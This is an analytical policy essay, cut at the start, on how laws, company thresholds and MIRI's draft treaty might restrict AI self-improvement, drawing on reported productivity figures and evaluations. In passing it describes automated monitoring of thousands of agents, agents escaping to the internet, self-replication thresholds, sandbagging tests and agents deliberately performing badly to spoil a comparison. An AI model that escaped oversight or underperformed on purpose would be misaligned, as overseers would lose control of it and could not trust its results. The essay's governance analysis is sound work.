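| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

An AI that does half the work on a project instantly speeds it up more than one that does 95% of the work at twice human speed. A limit on the share of work AI may do would forbid the second but might permit the first.

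The *p* in the formula is a share of working time, so the 80% figure for merged lines can't be used as its value. If typing code took up 30% of an engineer's week, an AI that wrote every line instantly would make the engineer only 1.4 times faster. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude produced more code and human review became the new bottleneck.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work backwards from the eightfold rise in code to the real gain. He observes that if engineers' work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. If that other work took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding would at most double the output. Anthropic reports eight times as much code, so the other work must have taken very little time to begin with, or AI must have sped it up too, or engineers must now be merging code that nobody would have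 thought worth writing before. Kwa cautions that the modelling assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but the fixes did little to bring the next model closer, and without Claude the company would have left most of them undone. Redwood Research has argued more generally that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. One reader of Redwood's post found this claim surprising, with some reason. If the 90% includes only code that a company has accepted into its main repositories, a reviewer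 must have thought each piece worth something.

Even an accurate productivity figure for engineers would not show how much faster models improve, since experiments also need chips, and a researcher with four times the output may simply wait longer for a machine. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the uplift to its staff were roughly ten times what it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the productivity figure and this estimate. The writer doubts that staff were four times as productive, and guesses that speeding up research labour about fivefold would by itself double the pace of progress. By Anthropic's estimate, a company could speed up its researchers enormously before anyone outside needed to worry, whereas by the writer's guess, the result of Anthropic's own survey would put the company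 most of the way to doubling.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a great deal of unpublished data from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays its main estimates. AI capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. The comparison relies on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The two statements are closer than they look, because one concerns capability gains and the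 other research speed, they are three months apart, and METR's interval is wide.

METR's estimate deserves more weight than the companies' numbers, because METR did not build the models and looked at what they could do rather than at levels of activity. But readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic used this right on a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Well-informed people also underestimated the effect while it was happening. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

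### Drawing the line by human direction

The most natural rule, which permits AI to work on AI as long as a person directs it, can forbid trivial work while allowing substantial AI research. The rule matches how people talk about tools, and it would clearly prohibit the sixth task. But it would also prohibit an agent that corrects spelling in the training code every night, because nobody asks for any particular correction. It would allow an engineer to tell an agent in one sentence to find a better way to train the next model and then read the report a week later, because the engineer has given direction.

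A drafter could ask for more, perhaps a minimum number of human interventions, but a company could comply without changing the work its model does. Somewhat under half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks were completed without any human help. A company that had to show human help could tell its engineers to check in every hour and type "continue".

Even a company that wants to direct its AI agents closely will find it hard at scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing them at one second each would take a person nearly 32 years. So an automated monitor checks every action before it happens, a second system reviews transcripts afterwards, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases a week. This may be a sensible way to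 catch agents that misbehave, but software does most of the supervising. Someone inside the company said of the bad days, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

A narrower version of the rule does better. The law could require an identified person to decide which goal to train for, whether to start a large training run, and whether a new technique goes into the next model. OpenAI says that people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so the company could comply today, and each decision would leave a record with a name and a date. But if agents produce the candidates, run the comparisons and write the recommendation, the person who signs has read only the agents' account of their own work. The rule would also do little to limit the speed of research. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate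 research substantially before fully automating it, and in that case people would still be making every decision the law required of them.

### Drawing it by share of the work

A numerical limit on AI's share of the work may be less objective than it looks, because the companies' own figures give several different numbers for much the same activity.

| Measure of AI's share | Company and date | Value |
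|---|---|---|
| Merged lines of code | Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% |
| All code, including scripts and experiments | Anthropic's leaders | 90% or more |
| Research work that AI "leads" | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
| Research work in which AI at least "collaborates" | Anthropic, August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Combined running time of agents and working time of staff | OpenAI, August 2026 | About 76% |

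The last figure is 3.1 divided by 4.1. If the law limited AI's share of the work to one half, Anthropic would be in breach if that share were measured by lines of code, but well within the law if it were measured by research that Claude leads. A drafter would have to pick a measure, and each gives odd results. Lines of code and hours of running time include a lot of work from the first two tasks on the ladder, which a ban has no reason to cover. The sixth task might take only a few pages of text a month, so an AI that directed an entire programme while forty engineers typed the code would barely show up in either measure.

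The running-time measure also becomes less reliable as agents improve. If OpenAI's agents did the same work in half the time, their 3.1 agent-workdays would become 1.55, and their share would fall from 76% to 61%. The company would be closer to compliance even though it had moved further from human control. A firm measured by lines of code could also lower its AI share by generating more code from hand-written templates, since Anthropic already counts automatically generated lines among those that Claude did not write. ControlAI's "major role" test has all of these problems if a regulator reads it as share of work.

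### Drawing it by uplift

Speed is closer to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, so a rule might prohibit AI help that makes research more than, say, twice as fast. Such a rule fails when applied to single tasks. The 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test is far above any plausible limit, but it was on one small program whose starting code may have been wasteful.

Applying the rule to a whole company requires estimating how fast the company would have gone without AI, and there is no AI-free version of the company to compare with. METR had extensive access and months to work, and its interval for the speedup still runs from 1.3 to 3, with a limit of two in the middle. A court would find it hard to convict on that evidence, and Anthropic, which estimated in August that it was below two, could have defended that estimate in good faith.

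Uplift also depends on who receives the help. If two students who could not have trained a language model on their own manage it with an AI agent, their speed-up is almost unlimited. They would break the rule even if their chatbot were worse than anything on sale, while a leading company that AI speeds up by a factor of 1.9 would not, although only the company is anywhere near building something dangerous. A large company could also get round the limit by hiring several hundred more researchers. Its hypothetical speed without AI would rise, so its uplift would fall, and it would build its next model sooner.

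One could drop the comparison and measure the models alone. In November, OpenAI proposed something close to this for other purposes. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should publish their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is lower for better predictions. On the company's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. If every company reported such a figure, outsiders could see progress speed up without studying anyone's research process. They could not see why, because bigger data centres and AI researchers both lower perplexity. The measure also covers only pre-training, and much of the recent improvement in AI has come afterwards. A rule based on it would limit the pace of progress whatever the cause, much like the general-capability ban.

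### Improvement with no self-improver

Like ControlAI's "major role" test, all three lines assume a single AI whose contribution somebody can weigh. The engineer Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argued against this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought the direct route to faster AI progress was to automate research and development, with many AI systems each doing part of the work. The products of that work feed back into the process, so the technology as a whole improves recursively even though no component modifies itself.

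At Anthropic in 2026, roughly speaking, one instance of Claude writes a code change and another reviews it for bugs before it can merge. Others judge whether coding sessions succeeded and compare the next steps that models and researchers proposed. Each has a limited job, and an inspector would not consider any of them a self-improving AI, yet the company's development has sped up.

A limit on the uplift from each AI tool could still allow a large total speedup. Suppose a law bans any AI tool that speeds up research by more than 20%, and a company uses ten tools that each speed it up by 10%. Every tool is legal, but if the gains multiply, the company goes 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as fast. The gains would probably overlap, so the real total would be smaller, but if they did multiply, eight such tools would be enough to more than double the company's speed. The law would have to measure the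 speedup of the whole research process, as Anthropic's index attempts to do and as METR attempted from outside.

Drexler was fairly hopeful, because if progress does not require a single agent with a will of its own, people can have very capable AI without building the kind of system that might want to take over. He also thought that people could oversee this process without slowing it down much. If he is right, a law requiring oversight might be easy to obey but leave the pace nearly unchanged, which would disappoint those who hope that a human step in every cycle would slow progress. Anthropic's trouble with code review suggests that he was too optimistic, at least for now, about oversight that involves reading everything. But a company whose reviewers are the bottleneck has a strong commercial reason to replace them, and Anthropic already has Claude review each change.

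### Co-improvement as the permitted kind

A ban on AI self-improvement could still allow "co-improvement", the goal that Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They accept that self-improving AI is dangerous, and suggest that developers instead train and test AI systems for their ability to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiments, so that both become better researchers. They expect this to be safer than cutting people out, and also quicker, since full self-improvement may take a long time to achieve.

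This has an advantage over the three lines above because it gives companies something to build. Much of the opposition to a ban comes from the benefits that faster research might bring, and a firm that can pursue those benefits lawfully has less reason to fight the rule. It would also change what companies measure. The usual benchmarks test whether a model can finish a task alone, so developers get better at producing models that do. A benchmark for how much a model adds to a human team would encourage them to build models that help people work.

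Co-improvement is a loose legal category. A generous reading covers both AL3 and AL4, which make up more than 90% of Anthropic's research, so Anthropic would not have to change anything. A stricter drafter could set the limit at AL3, where the person directs the work closely. That would have affected under 1% of the company's work in February and 26% in August, so it is at least a line that the industry is crossing now. The company's own records would be the evidence for which side a task falls on, and engineers who knew this could word their messages to put a task on the permitted side.

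Assisted and autonomous research can also use the same model. An agent that can discuss a hypothesis with a researcher, suggest the experiment and interpret the outcome has nearly all the skills it needs to do the work without the researcher. Co-improvement therefore describes a use, and a rule that permits it would have the usual weakness of rules on use, which is that nothing in the system itself prevents other uses. Weston and Foerster recommend co-improvement partly for its speed, so it offers little to anyone whose main fear is that AI will advance faster than governments can respond.

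A test of whether the people matter would give the idea some legal force. A regulator could require a company to run a sample of its projects twice, once with its researchers contributing as usual and once with the agents working alone, and have outside experts compare the results without knowing which was which. If the versions with people were clearly better, the company would be co-improving in a sense that Weston and Foerster would recognise. If the experts could not tell them apart, the researchers would be involved in name only. Anthropic's comparison of next steps is a crude version of this test, and by that measure its researchers still add something, because they beat the models about four times in five when they choose well. The test would be expensive, and a company could spoil it by making the agents perform badly alone. It would also be awkward as a law, because a company could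 fall into breach by installing a better model in a workflow that had been legal.

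## Thresholds in company policies and European law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined a threshold at which AI that does AI research becomes dangerous enough to require a response. A company that reaches its threshold must do something, such as tighten its security, but does not necessarily have to stop, as it would at a red line. Each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether it has reached it, and can change it. European law covers some of the same risks but mostly lets the companies set the thresholds.

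### What the companies measure

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with their work in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. The leading indicator of this is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model brings about an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in a fifth of the time such an advance took in 2024, and that the company sustains this pace for several months. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

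OpenAI had not written that standard, so after reaching the threshold it would decide what it had to do to resume. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that the company certifies itself. Outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and sandbagging, but none tested it for self-improvement. The critique adds that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from models that already beat people at narrow tasks.

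The Critical rule was first tested in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its coming model Astra. According to *Path to Astra*, which it published a month later, the company suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. It then confirmed that Astra was Critical and began releasing it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The halt was partial and short, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

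Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a single threshold for automated research, which the company can reach in either of two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Gains from hiring more people or buying more chips do not count.

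To meet Anthropic's threshold, the pace of AI progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the scale must grow by 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

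Anthropic has reworded this test twice since February 2026. In April, it explained that the February wording could mean either faster progress in capabilities or more productive researchers, and that it meant the first (Anthropic, 2026). In July, it decided that the test would not be met if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was constant or slowing. In that case, AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and there would be no reason to expect further acceleration. The decision makes sense for a test of runaway growth. But it means that AI could do most of a company's research without meeting the speed test, as long as the company kept to its old pace, and people who worry about losing oversight would want to know about that as well.

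Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version of September 2025, also sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI development and for automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The framework does not quantify "substantially", which leaves the company more discretion than Anthropic has with its factor of two.

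| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Ability to replace all research staff, or doubled progress plausibly due to automation | Expected and fastest observed rates without much AI help | Security projects, full logging, alignment tests, reports open to outside review |
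| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster through use of the model | Historical rates | Strengthen security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to replace any one AI research team | Comparable cost | Strengthen security further and justify large-scale internal use |

A company could exceed Anthropic's threshold, a twofold increase in the rate of progress, and still be far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Based on benchmark scores alone, METR estimated Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate is very close to the twofold threshold and far below the fivefold one.

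### Measuring acceleration after the fact

A speed test of this kind detects faster research only after it has happened. Researchers use AI to design a model, train it over weeks or months, and then run it on benchmarks, so the score reflects how productive the research was some time earlier. The company also needs scores from several models to distinguish a faster pace from one lucky release. By then, the newest of those models is already helping to develop the next one.

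Averaging makes the delay worse. Suppose progress runs at its normal pace for six months and then doubles. After a full year the average speed-up is only 1.5, although progress has been twice as fast for the last six months. OpenAI's lagging indicator has the same problem, more severely. If a generation takes four weeks and "several months" means four months, the company will have gone through about four generations before the test is met.

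Anthropic's verdicts of 2026 show the delay at work. In February it found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold at the time, which was the ability to automate entry-level research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later a rewrite of the policy removed that threshold. (A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers sabotage by models working inside AI companies, took over some of its purpose.)

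In August, Anthropic's public report put the speed-up below twofold, but the private version gave a less certain estimate (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

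Anthropic next assessed Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic nevertheless estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. Anthropic gave a figure of about 1.7 in a later card for a smaller model, and METR then arrived at 1.9 after adding models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate depended on which models the evaluators could see. Someone who knew only the public ones could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

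The word "expect" in Anthropic's policy offers a way around the delay, which the company used in November. On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares, it warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold, though it had designated none of its current models as exceeding it (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated on 9 November that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, an amended filing declared that Anthropic had met it, based on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

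Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. But a forecast is harder to check than a benchmark. The filing leaves out which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when. Zinner adds that Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen. A company can therefore predict acceleration in time but has to ask outsiders to trust it, or measure acceleration late with evidence they may be able to inspect. Relying on a forecast was the more cautious choice here, because Anthropic declared that a threshold had been met when it could have continued to deny it.

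The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy commits it to ambitious research on security, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from staff and models. The policy also included an automated search for ways round its safeguards that would outperform the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic had already completed this on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. These measures may well make automated research safer, but they would not slow it.

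On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He had also postponed the start of the next model's pre-training from November to January, and said that no incident caused the delay. A fixed wait sets a minimum time for each cycle of self-improvement, which by Ord's mathematics prevents the most explosive growth, but a two-week minimum still allows very fast growth.

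### The withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain something closer to a ban. In the first version, of September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in its rewrite of 24 February 2026.

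Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers determine how fast the industry moves, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

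Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good protections and its own are worse. In the case that seems most likely, a close race in which some competitors are careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

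In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The complaint is fair, because a pledge to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped the pledge just as it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached one of its own thresholds. Anthropic's argument against pausing while rivals continue is also reasonable, but it does not apply to a pause that binds everyone. Together, these points support the campaigners who want governments to draw the line.

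### How replication stopped being a trigger

Replication used to stand beside self-improvement in these policies, and all three companies have since moved it down or out.

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated "autonomous replication and adaption" as a trigger for stronger safeguards. On 15 October 2024 the company changed the trigger to a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically change the level of protection. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at that level justified the stronger standard. The same revision added a threshold for AI research. The July 2026 version has no threshold for replication and mentions it only in the history of changes.

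Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this level and relied instead on levels for reasoning that would help a model undermine human control.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, splitting an older category called Model Autonomy. It kept self-improvement among the capabilities it tracks, which come with thresholds and duties. It moved replication to a list of research topics, which have neither, because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category again if research shows a greater danger.

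OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. It must have a plausible path to severe harm, tests must be able to measure it, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The replication experiments of 2026 strengthen the case that replication meets the first two. Critics of those experiments pointed out that it is still arguable whether the danger is new. Whether it can be remedied depends on how quickly defenders could find the copies. OpenAI's definition also excludes any harm that relies on another tracked capability, so an agent that spread by hacking would presumably count under cybersecurity. That may be the strongest reason a separate category for replication would look empty.

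I. J. Good's machine would have needed to improve itself but not to copy itself, and the companies have in effect adopted the same view of the danger. They may be right that self-improvement matters more. But it is strange that they dropped the safeguards attached to replication while models' measured ability to replicate was rising, since none of them justified the change by saying that models were unlikely to acquire that ability.

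### Self-replication and self-improvement in European law

GovAI describes company policies as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, prohibits practices such as social scoring and certain forms of manipulation, but not self-replication or self-improvement.

Both appear instead in recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. The recital lists risks that international discussions have identified in the most capable general-purpose models, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. It helps interpret Article 55, which obliges providers of such models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than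 10²⁵ operations, the level at which ControlAI's training licence would begin.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under loss of control, it lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models as ways people might lose the ability to direct or shut down a model. It also lists the capacity to automate AI research as a capability to examine.

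A signatory then defines its own tiers of risk, decides which are acceptable, and does not go ahead with a model whose risk falls outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets the new legal requirements, has tiers under the same four headings. So in Europe a company that trained a model able to copy itself would not break any prohibition, but it would have to show that it had assessed the risk and had adequate safeguards. Its own policy requires much the same, but under the Act a regulator can challenge its claims and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

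The Code is stricter about replication once it happens. If a model's weights leave the company's systems, whether a thief takes them or the model takes them itself, a signatory must report the breach within five days of learning of it. This is close to a reporting rule for breakout, but it probably would not have covered the small escapes at OpenAI in May 2026, when agents reached the internet with no sign that they took their weights with them.

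### Models that never reach the market

These duties apply to models placed on the European market, but automated AI research happens before a model reaches the market or with models that never do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules, as they stood in 2025, treat AI that companies use internally. It identifies three gaps: the scope of the rules is ambiguous, compliance is checked at single points in time, and regulators know much less than the companies do.

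The Act is ambiguous in scope. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before release. According to recital 97, the duties also do not apply to a model that its provider uses only internally, if that use is not essential to supplying a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that agents designing its next model are not essential to the service it sells today, and a regulator could reply that the next model is the service. Signatories to the Code agree to assess a model over its whole life, including development before release. This narrows the gap but helps little with a model that the company never means to sell.

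Unreleased models were behind much of what happened in 2026, including most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic also came from unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October.

A one-time check suits a product that is finished when it goes on sale, but an internal research system changes whenever engineers add a tool, a newer model or another thousand agents. It may move from assistance to something close to autonomy without any event that prompts a new assessment. As for what regulators know, Anthropic's public and private reports in August differed on the point that mattered, and outsiders learned this only because the company had let METR read both.

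Anthropic's voluntary policy covers more internal use of its models than the Act clearly does. Its regular risk reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. Google DeepMind likewise extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use at the advanced research levels. But these are promises that the companies can revise. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

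## MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research, and how a ban could be checked

A rule against AI improving AI, or a company threshold for it, requires someone to judge how much of a piece of research the AI did. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, would avoid that judgement by restricting the research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, whether people or machines do it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades.

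Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty restricts what anyone may research, which is a third approach besides function bans and general-capability bans. The treaty also prohibits superintelligence and limits the compute used in training.

Scher and colleagues think a compute limit would not be enough by itself. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, a developer could build the same system with 1/243 of the compute. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which the MIRI team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh, by the same estimate. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

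### What Article VIII restricts

The article covers research in four categories:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- ways of training AI across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or of evading the treaty's compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
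- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three are there partly to help inspectors detect violations. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could produce some that nobody tracks. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general AI abilities.

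A Research Controls division, staffed by representatives of the member states, would classify restricted work as either Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue if the state where it happens monitors it and makes it available to the division. States would have to prevent Banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division would answer researchers' questions about what is restricted and change the boundaries as the technology changes. A Narrow Path leaves questions about the boundaries to the courts.

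The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that argues for such a treaty, has a broader version. Its *Article VIII* omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically", and covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Read literally, it would restrict research on making an existing chatbot cheaper to run. It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whereas the MIRI paper restricts such work only if it leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspection.

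### One rule for human and AI researchers

Under ControlAI's rule, a company that uses a language model to write a hyperparameter search has to determine whether the model played a major role. Under Article VIII, it has to determine whether the result is a significantly better way of training general-purpose AI, no matter how much of the code an agent wrote.

This also covers improvements that several models and engineers make together. Nobody has to work out how much each contributed, because the rule applies to the method they find. The same principle applies to chips. A Narrow Path would let Nvidia use AI to design chips, while Article VIII would restrict the design work whether Nvidia's software or its engineers did it.

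Judging the size of an advance is still difficult. If a company makes 35 changes to its training code, and each cuts the compute it needs by 2%, together they halve the compute needed. The division could add up such gains, but it would have to track every change. Article VIII also restricts only new methods. An agent that trained its own successor with textbook techniques would not breach it, so only the compute limits would restrict that training. The article doesn't cover replication either, because copying a model doesn't advance any method.

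### The cost, and the unsettled details

Article VIII would stop much of the work that A Narrow Path still lets human researchers do, closing a gap in that plan. It would also end the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster recommend, at least where the joint work made general-purpose AI significantly better.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the damage outside AI negligible, but their fourth category extends well into the chip industry. They say penalties may need to be severe, and they suggest in a footnote that states might consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence to everyone's detriment.

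The main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Its constitutionality is uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Aaron Scher, the paper's first author, covered this history in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), and called the law ambiguous. A ban on publishing a training method would raise the same free-speech problem, and the danger would be less obvious.

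One reader asked online whether the article amounts to a committee that decides what counts as research towards human-level general AI and bans it. A member of the MIRI team replied that they had no good answers yet about the details and might spend a couple of months on them.

The reader suggested some tests, which they called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as driving a car. Or a regulator might ban a system if other researchers could copy it into another field and it worked well there. The transfer test is attractive because someone can run the experiment, and it doesn't matter who built the system. But it works best in hindsight. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly for the specific task of translating text, and its breadth became clear only later. The reader also worried that a committee under constant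 pressure to loosen the rules could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary.

### Watching the researchers

Article IX sets out how states would check that nobody is doing banned research. In each country, a domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. A company whose AI agent found a better training method overnight would presumably need this reporting channel.

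The draft suggests three international tools. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. States would track where those people are employed, and auditors from the two countries would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would track researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs, and would take the auditors from an international agency.

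This works only if the number of people is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the relevant hardware companies. At least several million have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is far too many to interview. The draft acknowledges that a project on some other kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers using common hardware, and that intelligence agencies could miss it.

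A researcher's home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, so someone working on a secret state project is unlikely to confess in them. Article X tries to compensate by protecting whistleblowers. Member states would offer them asylum, and any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report would be void.

Article X also allows challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories, which are the ones that matter most. The draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services, so a refusal would at least arouse suspicion.

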